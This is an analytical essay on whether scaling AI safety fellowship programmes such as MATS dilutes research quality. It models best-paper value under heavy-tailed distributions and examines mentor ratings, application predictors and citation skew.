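Weak papers can also do harm without misleading anyone. Andrew Gelman's blog (2017) argued that the food researcher Brian Wansink's work could take grants, journal space and public attention from better research, and make careful work harder to trust. Mastroianni concedes that bad ideas waste time and resources, and that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime. Such a delay would be serious for AI safety, since many people in the field expect very powerful AI within years.

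### A model of the best paper

How much a larger literature improves the best paper depends on the shape of the tail. Nobody has measured the value of safety papers, so the model here is only an illustration. Suppose value follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a paper is worth more than *v* is 1/*v*^*a*, for any *v* above 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The expected value of the best of *n* papers is then approximately:

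Γ(1 − 1/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

The first factor (Γ is the gamma function) doesn't depend on *n*, and equals 1.77 when *a* = 2. The best of 100 papers would then be worth 17.7 on average, and the best of 200 would be worth 25.1. Doubling the number of papers multiplies the best paper's average value by √2, or 1.41.

| Distribution of value | Share of value in the top 1% of papers | Rise in the best paper, from 100 to 200 papers |
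|---|---|---|
| Pareto, *a* = 1.5 | 22% | 59% |
| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 10% | 41% |
| Pareto, *a* = 3 | 5% | 26% |
| Lognormal, as spread out as the physicists' citations | 10% | 27% |

A Pareto exponent *a* of about 2 is plausible if citations are a reasonable measure of a paper's value. The citation shares that Chu and Evans found for the top 1% of papers in electrical engineering correspond to an *a* of about 2.1 when the field was small and 1.6 when it was large. When *a* = 2, the best of 200 papers holds only about 6% of their total value, so Mastroianni's claim that the best work is basically all that matters would require a much heavier tail.

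If value followed a normal curve instead, going from 100 to 200 papers would move the best one from 2.51 to 2.75 standard deviations above average. As calculated earlier, the luckiest of 100 equally good SAE variants would also appear to be 2.51 standard deviations above average. More attempts raise the best score even when the differences between papers are only noise, so the benefit of volume depends on how well the field can tell real differences from noise.

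Suppose readers give each paper a score that correlates 0.5 with its true value, and the field builds on the paper with the top score. In the normal model, that paper's expected true value is the correlation times the expected top score.

| Papers | Correlation of score with value | True value of the top-scoring paper (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
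| 200 | 0.46 | 1.26 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.38 |

Doubling the number of papers adds 0.12 standard deviations if screening stays as good as before. The gain disappears if the correlation falls below about 0.46. Raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.55, with no extra papers, would help as much as doubling the number of papers.

The correlation could plausibly fall from 0.50 to 0.38. Suppose each score is the average of several readers' independent opinions, and the number of papers doubles while the total number of opinions stays the same. Each paper then gets half as many opinions, which lowers the correlation by that much, and the field picks a worse paper from 200 than it would have from 100. To pick an equally good one, it would need nearly 60% more reading in total.

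The starting figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is close to the correlation implied by a scenario in *Counting publications and citations* (2013). In that scenario, 10% of papers have a high impact and 10% are highly cited, but only 3% are in both groups, which gives a correlation of a little under 0.5.

The normal-distribution model probably understates the case for publishing more papers. If the value of papers is heavy-tailed and readers' errors in judging it are not, an extraordinary paper stands out enough that even hurried readers will notice it. The field also builds on many papers at once, so it doesn't need to rank the best one first.

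The model overestimates the extra papers by assuming that they are as good as the old ones. If quality is normally distributed and the extra papers average half a standard deviation worse, each has about a fifth of the chance of landing 2.5 standard deviations above the old average. The chance falls less with a Pareto tail. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact is significantly lower than that of MATS fellows. If a SPAR paper were worth half as much as a MATS paper and the tail exponent *a* were 2, it would have a quarter of the chance of clearing any high bar. SPAR's 130 projects would then produce about as many outstanding results as 33 MATS papers, which is still a worthwhile addition if the projects cost little to run and take little effort to screen.

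### Predicting which fellows will do well

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well features such as education, experience and coding-test scores predict the ratings that mentors later gave. The features explained 8% of the variance in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. In its overview, MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", which is lower than two of the three figures.

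The summary may still be about right. A regression with many features and few people fits noise, and these regressions had only 55 to 67 people each. If MATS used the five features it lists for cohort 7 and the nine it lists for later cohorts, the standard correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

Explaining a quarter of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, which is poor for ranking individuals but very useful for choosing a cohort. Suppose that 2,200 people apply and that 22 of them, the top 1%, could do outstanding work. If MATS admitted the 120 applicants with the highest scores, it would get about 8 of the 22, compared with about 1 if it chose at random. Under these assumptions, doubling the cohort to 240 would bring in about 4 more, less than half as many as the first 120 places.

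Applications may also be more informative than the ratings suggest, because of range restriction. MATS can compare applications with ratings only for the people it admitted, and nearly all of them had strong applications. When everyone in a group is similar on some measure, that measure can't explain much of the difference between them. If application scores vary half as much among fellows as among all applicants, a correlation of 0.35 among fellows corresponds to about 0.60 among all applicants.

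MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in three consecutive cohorts, applicants' coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. When one successful and one unsuccessful applicant were compared at random, the successful one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be a mistake, because applicants who get in despite a low score usually have some other strength, such as an excellent research record, and so do about as well as the strong coders. A low score could still be a bad sign among the people MATS turned down. MATS could find out by admitting a few applicants with low coding scores at random.

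Reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports the correlations between these scores and later results, which come much closer to testing whether anyone can identify successful projects in advance.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentor rating | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
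| 8 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Each comparison with publication included 76 to 100 fellows, so a true correlation of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed. Cohort 9 was also too recent for most of its fellows to have published. Still, even though reviewers had detailed plans, their scores barely predicted who would publish. This supports the defenders' view that projects are hard to judge in advance.

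The support is limited, because publication is a weak measure of value. Nearly three-quarters of fellows in the older cohorts had published, so publication is not a rare success. Counting publications also gives a small SAE variant the same weight as subliminal learning. An ambitious plan might deserve a high score but take three years to publish, or fail for reasons worth knowing. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* itself calls publication a narrow outcome.

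A better test would have reviewers rank the plans now and experts identify the few most valuable papers five years later, to see whether those papers came from plans ranked near the top. This would still need a lot of data. If five of 500 plans led to outstanding papers, a random ranking would put at least four of those five in the top half about a fifth of the time.

### Mentor ratings as a test of dilution

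If many weaker fellows had entered as cohorts grew, mentors' ratings should have fallen. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The mean rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5, and the share of high ratings was larger in cohort 9 than in cohort 6 by more than chance would easily explain. The ratings show no sign of dilution and little sign of steady improvement. Kidd said before cohort 9 began that mentors' ratings had consistently increased, but that statement was about technical ability, and these averages also cover other qualities.

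MATS need not have lowered its standards to grow, because the number of applicants rose faster than the number of places. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, applicants rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10, while places rose by about half.

The ratings can't settle the dispute between Kidd and Oliver Habryka over dilution, partly because of a halo effect. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variance in these scores. Some of this overlap may be real, since people who are good at one of these things are often good at the others. But a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may also mark up the fellow's knowledge of AI safety.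 If later fellows ran better experiments but understood less about why AI might be dangerous, as Habryka believes, the change might not show up in the ratings.

Mentors' standards can also shift. Mentors probably judge fellows against other fellows and junior colleagues they know, so if everyone got weaker together, the ratings might not change. Newer mentors also have different priorities, as Kidd conceded. AI agents make ratings from different years harder to compare, because a fellow in 2026 can produce in a week what would have impressed a mentor as a month's work in 2024.

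A drop in average ability that is too small to notice could also greatly reduce the share of exceptional fellows. Given the spread of ratings, a comparison of cohorts 6 and 9 could miss a change of about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a normal curve, a drop of that size would cut the share of fellows who are at least 2.5 standard deviations above the old average by almost 60%. Average ratings are therefore a poor test if exceptional fellows matter most.

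### How skewed the citations are

In late November 2026, MATS reported more than 17,000 citations for its roughly 215 papers, and an h-index of 59. So 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each, and the other 156 have at most 59 each. Those 156 papers have at most 9,204 citations in total (156 × 59), which leaves at least 7,796 for the top 59. The top 27% of papers therefore hold at least about 46% of the citations.

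That is the least skew the figures allow, and the real skew is probably much greater. The average is 79 citations per paper. A lognormal distribution with that average and that h-index would have a median of about 23. The top tenth of papers would have about 60% of the citations, and the top two would have more than a fifth. Going from 100 to 200 papers would then raise the expected citation count of the most-cited paper by about 40%, much the same as in the Pareto model with *a* = 2.

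Some of the skew comes from age, because a paper posted in October has had little time to collect citations. In MATS's publication tracker, mean citations are above 40 for both groups of cohort 5 fellows and about 2 for cohort 9. Fame and subject matter also affect citations. MATS's list includes the 2023 paper on sycophancy, and much of that paper's team worked at Anthropic. A paper from a leading AI company gets attention that a paper by a fellow working alone would not. The citation figures fit the heavy-tail argument, but they don't separate a paper's value from its authors' prominence.

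### Where the strongest results came from

Subliminal learning is the clearest success. Anthropic lists Alex Cloud and Minh Le, both from its Fellows Program, as joint first authors, and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI as last author. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) presented it as a reason for more thorough safety checks. Evans was also senior author of the emergent misalignment paper, whose authors included a MATS fellow.

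A third strong result is *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which describes a way to change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists it among MATS's notable outputs and records that it won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2024, a leading language-processing conference.

If strong results came mainly from the number of attempts, mentors should produce them roughly in proportion to how many fellows they take. But two of these three results share a senior author. With 100 equally productive mentors, the chance of any such overlap among three results would be about 3%. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because these are famous examples rather than a random sample, and a well-known senior author helps make a paper famous. Still, the overlap fits Sinatra and colleagues' finding that some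 scientists consistently get more out of their projects than others.

If mentors do account for most of the difference, how a program grows matters more than how much it grows. MATS has grown mostly by adding mentors, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from 2 in winter 2025 to 1.2 in summer 2026. The newer mentors may be as good as the original ones, especially since MATS now turns down most candidates, and each fellow may get closer supervision. But nobody yet knows whether the newer mentors will produce strong results at the same rate. MATS could begin to find out by taking papers of the same age from long-standing and newer mentors and counting how many in each group other researchers have replicated or built on.
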